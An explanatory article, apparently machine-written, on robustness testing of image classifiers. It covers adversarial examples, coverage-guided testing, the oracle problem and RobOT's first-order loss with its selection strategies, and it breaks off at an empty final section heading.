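# Robustness-oriented testing of deep learning systems and whether its failures predict real-world errors

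## What robustness testing is and what predicting a real-world error would mean

Robustness testing is a search for mistakes that a deep learning system makes when its inputs are changed slightly. A tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph, alters it in a way that should not matter, and checks whether the output stays the same. If the output changes, the tester has found a failure, and developers usually retrain the system with the altered input added to its training data. Since 2017, software engineers have built many tools that automate this search, and the tools find many failures. It is harder to determine whether those failures have much to do with the mistakes the same system makes once people rely on it.

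### The panda

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. It uses a neural network with parameters $\theta$, the weights on the connections between the network's units. The loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong the network is on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It computes this gradient and moves the weights in the opposite direction, many thousands of times.

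The same calculus works on the image. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to $x$ shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the network more wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

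The best-known case is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, threw away everything but its sign, and moved each value by 0.007 in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), \qquad \epsilon = 0.007$$

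GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures are the same picture.

The $\epsilon$ in the formula is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed between the original image (the seed) and the altered one. A robustness figure means little without both $\epsilon$ and the norm, which defines how distance is measured. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, distance is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.007 lets the tester shift every value by that much at once. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. GoogLeNet takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, and shifting each of them by 0.007 gives an $L_2$ distance of $0.007 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 2.7$. An $L_2$ budget of 2.7 would also allow a large change to a few pixels, which the $L_\infty$ budget of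 0.007 rules out.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes have large effects because networks behave almost linearly. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes very little. Random noise does not have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Ordinary camera noise looks much more like random noise than like adversarial changes.

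Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change that makes the network classify the panda as a gibbon acts on the 32-bit numbers fed to the network, and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. Saving the altered image as an ordinary picture file therefore removes the change, and the network classifies it as a panda again. The panda is still the standard illustration, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also introduces the problem with it.

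### Testing comes to neural networks

Adversarial examples came out of machine learning, but the idea of treating them as bugs and building tools to find them systematically came from software engineering. Software testers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, to gauge how thorough the tests are. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed why this measure fails for neural networks, because a single randomly picked input could run 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The code is mostly arithmetic that runs on every input, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights.

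They proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The testing tool DeepXplore changes a seed input step by step along a gradient that increases both the disagreement between several networks trained for the same task and the output of some neuron that no earlier test had activated. The user can restrict the changes to plausible ones, such as different lighting or specks of dirt on the lens. On average, the tool produced a failing input within one second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network steered correctly to the left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Unlike the change to the panda image, this darkening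 could occur naturally, for example at dusk.

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, describes DeepGauge, which soon generalised neuron coverage into a set of finer criteria. DeepHunter added fuzzing, which repeatedly mutates inputs at random and keeps the mutants that reach something new. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers, most of them variations on one loop: pick a seed, mutate it, measure the coverage, and repeat until the coverage target is met or the computing budget runs out. The loop rests on the assumption that wider coverage makes finding errors more likely, but Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, had already dropped coverage, citing experiments that found little correlation between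 it and robustness, and used the loss to guide their search instead.

Empirical robustness is a model's accuracy on the adversarial examples that a specified attack generates from a specified dataset. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the attack and the dataset as well as the model.

### Repair without a patch

Programmers fix a failure in ordinary software by editing some lines of code. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses the term "failure region" for a set of failing inputs that one change to the program eliminates.

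Developers cannot correct a misclassified panda by editing a line of code in GoogLeNet, because no line deals with pandas. They do not write a network's rules, and Pei and colleagues note that they can influence them only indirectly, through the training data, the features and the architecture. So they add the failing inputs to the training set, each with the label they believe correct, and minimise the average loss over the old and new data together. This retraining may change any of the network's weights. The original failure may remain, and the network's behaviour may change, for better or worse, on images that nobody tested. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which was a large improvement but far from a complete fix. Its average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%.

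Wang and colleagues argue that revealing a bug is enough to justify a test of ordinary software, but that the value of a test input for a neural network depends on how retraining on it changes the network. This is a fair point that much of the earlier testing literature left out.

### Who decides that the output is wrong

To call an output a failure, a tester has to know what the right output was. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's desired behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. A tester can check a square-root program by squaring its answer, but nobody has a formula for checking whether an image shows a panda.

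DeepXplore gets around this by comparing networks. If one driving network turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks make, and networks do sometimes share mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in others with different architectures or training data.

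Most tools take the simpler approach of copying the seed's label onto the altered input, on the assumption that a small change does not alter what the picture shows. This is reasonable for the panda at 0.007. The assumption can fail with bigger budgets, or with tools that redraw an image using a generative model. The picture may become unrecognisable, or it may clearly show something else, as when a 3 drifts into an 8 and the classifier correctly answers 8. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define a valid input as one that people who know the domain recognise as belonging to it and can confidently label. The classifier itself does not reject invalid inputs. If it was built for animal photographs, it will accept a photograph of a car and return the name of an animal. Automatic validity checkers exist, but *Benchmarking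 Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used human assessors because such checkers test only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is still correct.

A failing test input is an altered input on which the model's output differs from its output on the seed, or from the correct label if it is known. Comparing against the correct label is better but more expensive.

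### The error rate in use

Software reliability engineers describe the use of a system by its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it will meet. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, carry the idea over to classifiers. With $Op(x)$ for the profile, the error rate in use is

$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}[\text{the model misclassifies } x]\; Op(x)\, dx$$

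The bracket equals 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, so $\lambda$ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input to arrive. (For digital images, which are finite in number, the integral is a sum.)

Eliminating a failure region lowers $\lambda$ only by the probability that an input from real use lands in that region, however many failing inputs a tool has found there. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1984 analysis of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal running to cause a failure, so users would not notice if all of them were fixed. Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which searches for failures, from operational testing, which runs the software on inputs drawn from the operational profile. Debug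 testing may find more bugs, but only operational testing yields an estimate of how often the software will fail.

Measuring accuracy on a test set is a form of operational testing if the set is a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, but often it is not. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of pandas and 20% of gibbons. Its error rate is 10.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but just under 2% at a zoo where 95% of visitors' photographs are of pandas and the rest are of gibbons. Developers commonly balance their datasets this way because they want decent performance on every class and do not yet know the mix of inputs in use, which may also change after release.

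### Four claims

"Test failures predict real-world errors" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

1. The same failure recurs in use.
2. The test score gives the error rate in use.
3. The test score ranks models correctly for use.
4. Retraining on the failures lowers the error rate in use.

Claim 1 is probably what most people have in mind. To confirm it, an investigator would fix a list of failing test inputs before release, collect the system's errors in use, and find the listed failures among them more often than expected by chance. The match need not be exact, since no camera will reproduce a test image value for value. It would be enough for the same kind of alteration to lead to the same wrong output, as might happen with the driving network at dusk. The prospects look poor for adversarial examples in the strict sense.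 Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs lie close to almost every image yet have extremely low probability, and admitted that they did not know how often they appear. Goodfellow calls them "very unlikely to occur naturally", but makes an exception for systems that have real adversaries, such as spam filters. Attackers change the operational profile of these systems.

Claim 2 is much stronger. Confirming it requires labelled random samples of inputs from the actual use of several systems, and the error rate in each sample must be close to the rate that the test score implied. The samples have to be large. To conclude with 95% confidence that $\lambda$ is below one in ten thousand, an investigator needs roughly 30,000 independent inputs without an error. There is reason to doubt the claim even before collecting data, because a tool that seeks out failures does not sample from the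 operational profile, and its success rate depends more on how hard the tool searches than on the photographs users supply.

Claim 3 is weaker, since it requires only that robustness scores rank models correctly by their error rate in use. Two models might fail 40% and 60% of robustness tests but err on only 1% and 2% of inputs in use. The scores would be useless as estimates of those error rates but good for choosing between the models. Finding that many models fall in the same order by test score as by error rate in use would confirm the claim. But ordinary accuracy already ranks models without extra testing, so a robustness score is worth adding only if it improves on that ranking.

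Testing claim 4 requires retraining one copy of a model on the failing inputs, giving another copy the same amount of additional training on other data, and comparing the two on inputs from real-world use. Some early results are encouraging. Pei and colleagues report that retraining on failing inputs gave accuracy up to 3% higher than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. In one digit-recognition experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. However, both measured accuracy on benchmark test sets, not on inputs from real-world use.

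Claim 4 can be true even when Claim 1 is false. Retraining a network on an image that no user would submit changes weights that the network applies to every image, so it may improve the results on some images that users do submit. Ordinary software differs in this respect, because fixing a bug that no user would trigger gains nothing. Goodfellow made this argument in response to the complaint that adversarial examples do not occur in practice. But changing the shared weights could equally make the results worse, so the argument shows only that Claim 4 is possible, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is true.

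### False alarms and false confidence

Tests can mislead in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a piece on testing specialist Cem Kaner's website, distinguishes a false alarm, where the tester believes a program failed although it behaved properly, from a miss, where the tester believes it passed although it did something wrong.

Both ideas must be broadened to apply to neural networks. The 3 that became an 8 is a false alarm in the original sense, since the classifier was right. If the concern is errors in use, a test input that the classifier does get wrong is also a false alarm when it has practically no chance of occurring in use. The panda is an example, at least where nobody is attacking the system. Such alarms waste money and effort, and people can identify many of them by looking at the failing inputs and asking whether similar ones ever occur in use.

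False confidence is the belief that a system is reliable because it did well on tests, when its error rate in use is high. Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. Exhaustive testing of GoogLeNet would take $256^{150{,}528}$ images. Even a useless model can get a good robustness score. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog". It misclassifies every image of anything else, but it passes every test that compares its outputs on the seed and the altered image, because no alteration changes its output.

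False confidence comes from inputs that the tests never reached, so inspecting the failing inputs will not expose it. Pei and colleagues cite a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a trailer after failing to recognise it as an obstacle. The trailer was white against a brightly lit sky, and the company's test set contained nothing like it.

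## How RobOT generates and selects test inputs

RobOT (robustness-oriented testing) generates altered images, retrains the model on them, and repeats until the model reaches a robustness level the user chose in advance. Most other testing tools for neural networks collect failing inputs but don't repair the model.

### The loop

The user gives RobOT a trained image classifier $f$, its training data $D$, a separate validation set $D_v$, a type of attack, and a required empirical robustness $r$, such as 80%.

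1. Attack $f$ on the images in $D_v$ and measure its accuracy on the resulting adversarial examples. If the accuracy is at least $r$, return $f$ and stop.
2. Otherwise, generate a set of altered inputs $D_t$ from the training data, using the current $f$ to guide the search.
3. Add $D_t$ to $D$, giving each altered input the correct label of its seed.
4. Retrain $f$ on the enlarged $D$ and go back to step 1.

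Wang and colleagues mention two more conditions that their pseudocode omits. The loop also ends when a testing budget runs out, and retraining must not reduce accuracy on unaltered images by more than the user will accept. No step estimates $\lambda$, the error rate in use. The accuracy check comes closest to estimating it, but only if the unaltered images resemble those the system will process in use.

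Their experiments use two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step formula that turned the panda into a gibbon. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{k} = \Pi\big(x^{k-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k-1}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the seed, and $\Pi$ moves any image outside the perturbation budget back to the budget's edge. PGD usually finds stronger adversarial examples than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after every step. Wang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps.

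Under RobOT's definition of empirical robustness, step 1 attacks the current model afresh in every round. The experiments seem to use a test that is easier to pass, measuring a model's accuracy on one set of 20,000 adversarial examples for each dataset, half from each attack. If the attacks targeted the original model, a retrained model could classify all 20,000 correctly and still fail on examples aimed at its own new weights.

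The RobOT paper considers stricter standards. One would require that, across a whole region of possible inputs, any two within a distance $\sigma$ of each other produce nearly the same output. This is extremely hard to test. Another, a metric called CLEVER, covers only the neighbourhood of a single image and can take hours per image. Accuracy under a specified attack is much faster to measure, and a developer can easily compare it before and after retraining.

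### The worst case inside the budget

Ideally, RobOT would choose $D_t$ so that the retrained model scores as high as possible. But the only direct way to evaluate a candidate set is to retrain the model on it, which is far too slow to do for thousands of candidates. RobOT needs a cheap sign that a test input will be useful in retraining, and Wang and colleagues took theirs from adversarial training. Write $W_i$ for the highest loss that any altered version $x'$ of the training image $x_i$ reaches within the budget:

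$$W_i(\theta) = \max_{\|x' - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{W_1(\theta) + \dots + W_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Researchers call this a min-max objective, because it minimises a maximum.

Changing a network's weights also changes which altered images are worst, so training on the current worst ones does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), from which RobOT takes the objective, justifies this training with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem shows that the gradient of the loss at the worst altered image gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial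 Training* that common network components such as ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, break the theorem's assumptions. In the 2017 experiments, the worst-case loss still fell consistently during training.

Adversarial training generates new altered images throughout training, as the weights change. RobOT generates a whole batch against a frozen model before retraining, so its worst cases become outdated as soon as the weights change. The next round of the loop generates new ones.

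RobOT sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much an input may change and looks for useful inputs anywhere within it. A smaller change does not raise an input's score, so RobOT differs from the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that flips the label. On handwritten digits, the FGSM attack in the RobOT experiments shifts each pixel value by 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1. If a shift of 0.1 were enough to make the network misread a 3, the attack would still use the full 0.3. The value of $\epsilon$ therefore largely determines how altered the test inputs look.

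### Scoring a test input by its loss

The obvious way to score a test input $x^t$ is by its loss. Wang and colleagues call this the zero-order loss (ZOL), because it uses the loss itself and none of its derivatives:

$$\mathrm{ZOL}(x^t, f) = J(\theta, x^t, y)$$

The label $y$ is the seed's correct label. For classifiers, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. GoogLeNet gave "panda" a probability of 0.577 on the original photograph, so the loss was 0.55. On the altered photograph, it gave "gibbon" a probability of 0.993, which left at most 0.007 for "panda", so the loss was at least 4.96.

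ZOL works well for comparing test inputs made from the same seed, but it is misleading across seeds. Suppose the highest loss in the budget is 2 around a sharp photograph and 9 around a blurred one. A test input with a loss of 1.9 from the sharp photograph is almost the worst case for its seed, yet ZOL ranks it below one with a loss of 3 from the blurred photograph, which is far from the worst case for its own seed. A developer who selected by ZOL would fill the training set with variants of the images that the model already found difficult.

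Wang, Ma and colleagues saw this spread in practice. They followed 20 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, through the steps of a PGD attack. The losses rose and then levelled off at widely different values. Another quantity fell consistently towards zero on all 20. They called it the first-order stationary condition, and RobOT adopted it as the first-order loss (FOL). (Xingjun Ma is an author of both papers.)

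### First-order loss

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the test input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)$, and $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all images within the budget around the seed $x_0$. Then

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x^t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \langle x - x^t, g \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Moving from $x^t$ to a nearby image $x$ changes the loss by roughly $\langle x - x^t, g\rangle$. FOL is therefore the largest further rise in loss, as estimated from the gradient, for any image within the budget. If $x^t$ is itself within the budget, FOL cannot be negative, because choosing $x = x^t$ gives 0.

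The definition asks for a maximum over a huge set of images, but a short calculation removes it. Split the step from $x^t$ to $x$ into two parts that pass through the seed:

$$\langle x - x^t, g\rangle = \langle x - x_0, g\rangle - \langle x^t - x_0, g\rangle$$

Only $\langle x - x_0, g\rangle$ depends on $x$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, each entry of $x - x_0$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The best choice is $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, which contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$ for every entry $i$. The sum of the $|g_i|$ is the $L_1$ norm of $g$, so

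$$\mathrm{FOL}(x^t) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^t - x_0, g\rangle$$

Estimated from this gradient, $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ is the largest increase in loss that any permitted change to the seed could produce, and $\langle x^t - x_0, g\rangle$ is the increase the test input has already produced. FOL is the first quantity minus the second. For example, with two pixels, $\epsilon = 1$ and $g = (3, -4)$, the largest possible increase is 7. Shifting the pixels by $(1, 0)$ produces an increase of 3, which leaves an FOL of 4. Shifting them by $(1, -1)$ produces the full 7, so the FOL is 0.

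The formula ignores the fact that pixels cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Most of a handwritten-digit image is pure black. If the gradient points toward darkening those pixels, the formula includes an increase in loss that no valid image can produce, and FOL stays above zero even at the true worst case.

FOL is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel of the test input has been pushed as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so FOL is too. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that a smaller FOL means a higher loss, and that the loss is highest when FOL is zero.

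The inference is safer for inputs whose loss an attack has already increased. Wang, Ma and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and sorted the resulting inputs into 20 groups by FOL, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOL had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and both relationships were roughly linear. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) treats a high FOL at the end of an attack as a sign of a rugged loss surface, on which successive steps of the attack point in different directions.

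### A missing term in the $L_2$ formula

Many testing tools measure distance with the $L_2$ norm, so Wang and colleagues derived a second formula for that case:

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x^t) = \epsilon\|g\|_2$$

This does not follow from their definition. The correction below comes from working through the definition directly, not from a published critique.

Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which $\langle x - x^t, g\rangle$ is at most $\|x - x^t\|_2\,\|g\|_2$. It then replaces $\|x - x^t\|_2$ with $\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ limits the distance from $x$ to the seed $x_0$, and the distance from $x$ to the test input can be as large as $2\epsilon$. The calculation used for the $L_\infty$ norm avoids the problem. Among all changes to the seed of length at most $\epsilon$, the one that gains most points straight along the gradient and gains $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Subtracting what the test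 input has already gained leaves

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x^t) = \epsilon\|g\|_2 - \langle x^t - x_0, g\rangle$$

In a two-pixel example, the seed is at $(0,0)$, the budget is 1, and the loss has gradient $(3,4)$ everywhere. The permitted images form a disc of radius 1 around the seed, and the loss is highest at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the point on the edge in the direction of the gradient. Moving from the seed to that point raises the loss by $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. This is the largest increase possible with a gradient of length 5 and a budget of 1, so a test input there should have an FOL of 0.

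| Test input | Distance from seed | FOL with both terms | The paper's $L_2$ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$, the seed itself | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $(0.3, 0.4)$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$, the worst case | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the mildest case | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The paper's formula gives the same score to the best and the worst possible test inputs. It is correct at the seed and wherever the change made so far is at right angles to the gradient, but in general it gives the rise in loss that a further step of length $\epsilon$ would bring if the budget started again from the test input. Since $\epsilon$ is the same for every test input, the formula ranks them purely by the length of the gradient, which is the steepness of the loss at that point. Wang, Ma and colleagues had proposed the new quantity because they considered the length of the gradient an unsuitable measure of convergence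 when the search has a fixed boundary.

Ranking test inputs by steepness can even reverse their order by loss. In the simplest two-class classifier, with one layer of weights $v$ and cross-entropy loss, the gradient has length $(1-p)\|v\|_2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A misclassified input with $p = 0.01$ therefore scores 99 times as high as a correctly classified one with $p = 0.99$. RobOT's rule that a smaller value means a higher loss is backwards for this classifier. In deep networks the relation can go either way, because the loss surface has flat regions at both high and low loss.

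Steepness is still useful to measure, because a model whose loss is steep around many images is fragile there. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower values they found on more robust models to a flatter loss. Dai, Mo and colleagues later used the formula as a measure of steepness in *TWINFUZZ*, a testing tool presented in 2026. They keep the version without the second term, search for inputs that maximize it, and at one point expand FOL as "First-Order Local sensitivity", which is a better name than first-order loss. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes FOL as the Euclidean distance between a test input and its seed, which matches neither version. For example, the two test inputs at distance 1 in the table have FOL values of 0 and 10.

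### Which test inputs to keep

Retraining on every test input would be slow and could reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so RobOT selects a subset. Its selection rules do not depend on where the inputs came from. Wang and colleagues released separate scripts for generation and selection, and they suggest other toolboxes for generation.

Suppose a tool has produced eight test inputs with FOL values of 9.0, 8.6, 8.1, 7.5, 5.2, 4.1, 1.8 and 1.0, and the developer can keep only four.

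The K-Multisection Strategy (KM-ST) aims to cover the range of values evenly, however the test inputs cluster within it. It divides the range into $k$ sections of equal width and picks the same number of inputs at random from each. With $k = 4$, the range from 1 to 9 splits into sections of width 2. KM-ST picks one of the two inputs with the lowest values, one of the four with the highest, and the inputs at 4.1 and 5.2, which are alone in their sections. Half of the original inputs had values above 7, but only a quarter of the selected inputs do.

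The Bi-End Strategy (BE-ST) takes half of its selection from each end of the list. Here it keeps 9.0, 8.6, 1.8 and 1.0.

The pseudocode for KM-ST does not specify what to do when a section has too few inputs, as would happen in this example if the developer wanted eight inputs, two from each section. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe a different rule, which splits the ranked list into parts with equal numbers of inputs. That would make KM-ST much closer to random selection, since every part of the list would contribute in proportion to its size. They report that KM-ST and random selection improved robustness by similar amounts. Their description may not match the code they ran, so it is hard to say how much of the similarity this rule explains.

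BE-ST is based on the idea that a mixture of strong and weak adversarial examples trains a model better than strong ones alone. Wang, Ma and colleagues found some evidence for a related idea. Their final model was more robust when they replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the training data. They then built a training schedule that starts with weak examples, which have high FOL, and steadily lowers the permitted FOL to zero. BE-ST instead puts strong and weak examples into the same training set, without a schedule.

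The missing term affects these rules less than one might expect. BE-ST takes both ends of the list, so it doesn't matter which end holds the strong examples, and KM-ST samples the whole range. But with the paper's $L_2$ formula, the two ends are where the loss surface is steepest and flattest, and the model may be confidently right where it is flat.

### DeepGini's alternative

The rival that Wang and colleagues chose for comparison does not look at the loss. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, wanted to help testers who have many unlabelled images and can pay people to label only some of them. Their score uses nothing but the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ that the model gives to the $N$ labels:

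$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

If two labels are drawn independently using the model's predicted probabilities, the chance that both are label $i$ is $p_i^2$. Summing this over all labels gives the chance that the two match, and the score is the chance that they differ. It is highest when the model considers every label equally likely and zero when it is certain.

| Test input | Model's probabilities | DeepGini score |
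|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 |

Testers would label D first and B last, because the model is most likely to be wrong where its confidence is lowest. The method is fast and needs no gradient, seed or correct label, all of which FOL requires, so it also works on unaltered photographs.

DeepGini gives low scores to confident mistakes. The altered panda, which the model labels "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, scores about 0.014 and would rank near the bottom of the list, although its loss is about nine times that of the original photograph. The score estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, and Wang, Wei and colleagues observe that this reasoning no longer applies once the tester knows that every input in the pool has already failed. RobOT's comparison uses pools of adversarial examples, which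 DeepGini was not designed to rank, so FOL's advantage in the retraining experiments should carry less weight.

### FOL-Fuzz

RobOT also has a generator of its own, FOL-Fuzz. It changes an image step by step to increase the objective

$$\mathrm{obj}(x') = \sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) - P(c_1) + w\cdot\mathrm{FOL}(x')$$

Here $c_1$ is the label that the model gives to the starting image, $c_2$ to $c_k$ are the next most probable labels, and $P$ is the probability of each label on the altered image $x'$. Raising the objective shifts probability from the starting label to the runners-up. The weight $w$ sets how strongly the search favours a high FOL. The paper writes this weight as $\lambda$, but it is unrelated to the error rate in use. Wang and colleagues set $k = 5$ and $w = 1$. This gives FOL and the probability terms equal weight, but they can still differ in influence because the probability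 terms together always lie between $-1$ and $1$, while FOL has no upper limit.

For each seed, the search goes as follows.

1. Put the seed on a working list.
2. Take an image $x$ off the list, record the model's label for it as $c_1$, and start with $x' = x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective at $x'$, multiply it by a learning rate of 0.1 and by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and add the result to $x'$. The random number helps to avoid duplicates.
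4. Check that $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and that its FOL is either at least as high as the highest so far or below a tiny threshold, $10^{-18}$. If so, add $x'$ to the working list. If the label has changed as well, save $x'$ as a failing test input.
5. After three rounds of steps 3 and 4, return to step 2. Move on to the next seed when the list is empty.

The two alternatives in step 4 supply BE-ST with inputs from both ends of the FOL range. KM-ST has no such version because the range of values isn't known in advance. However, the objective only pushes FOL upwards, so the search finds inputs with very low FOL only by chance, and at $10^{-18}$ the gradient must have almost vanished. According to Wang and colleagues, a high FOL marks a weak adversarial example. If so, FOL-Fuzz steers towards weak examples and relies on the probability terms to make them fail. If FOL instead measures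 steepness, FOL-Fuzz steers towards the places where the loss is steepest. Under either interpretation, it doesn't search for the worst case in the min-max objective.

The pseudocode also lets images exceed the fixed budget. Step 4 measures distance from the image that step 2 took off the list, which may already have been altered. Each alteration can add up to $\epsilon$, so after five alterations an image may be $5\epsilon$ from the original seed. The outer loop can add to this drift because it draws its seeds from training data that already includes the previous round's test inputs. Drift this large weakens the case for copying the seed's label. PGD avoids it by bringing every image back within the budget around the original seed.

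The way the pseudocode records labels causes a similar problem. Suppose the model misclassifies a panda image as "gibbon" and the image goes back on the working list. When its turn comes, the pseudocode records "gibbon" as $c_1$ and tries to move the image away from that label. If the model then classifies it as "panda", the label has changed, so the pseudocode saves a correctly classified panda as a failing test input. Retraining on this image would do little damage because its label is right, but counting it would inflate the number of failures found. The paper's prose describes comparing labels with that of the original seed. An implementation that did this, and also measured distance from that seed, would avoid both problems.

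Wang and colleagues stress that FOL-Fuzz needs little computation, since its main work is calculating one gradient per step, whereas coverage-guided tools record neuron activity and update the coverage after each new input. This slightly understates the computation, because FOL already contains a gradient, so the gradient of the objective includes second derivatives. Standard software can calculate it with a small multiple of the usual computation. The search is otherwise similar to that of DLFuzz, an older coverage-guided tool. According to *Aster*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Wei and colleagues, DLFuzz also raises the probabilities of rival labels and lowers that of the original one, but adds the outputs of selected neurons where RobOT adds FOL.

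In their 2024 paper, Wang, Wei and colleagues identify two practical weaknesses in FOL-Fuzz. On some seeds, FOL settles quickly while the label stays the same, and the few steps allowed then produce no failing input. On others, it settles slowly, and the working list fills with intermediate images that the search must process before it reaches the next seed. They also found that FOL-Fuzz produced far fewer failing inputs on models that were already adversarially trained. Because RobOT repeats its search after each round of retraining, every successful round makes the next search harder.

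### QuoTe

*QuoTe* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022; journal volume dated 2023) generalizes RobOT into a framework that lets users choose which property to improve. It covers fairness as well as robustness, and extends the experiments from images to tabular data, such as loan-application records.

Fairness testing also fits this loop. A typical fairness test takes one person's record, changes a protected attribute such as sex or race, and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. Like a robustness test, it makes a change that should not matter, but the change replaces one category with another instead of slightly shifting thousands of pixel values. The retraining step carries over, and so does ranking test inputs by how much they are expected to help with retraining. Chen and colleagues suggest that others could adapt the framework to text and to further properties. They also found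 that choosing test inputs at random sometimes worked nearly as well as KM-ST, a result that Wang, Wei and colleagues quote alongside their own.

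## Controlled experiments on retraining with failing test inputs

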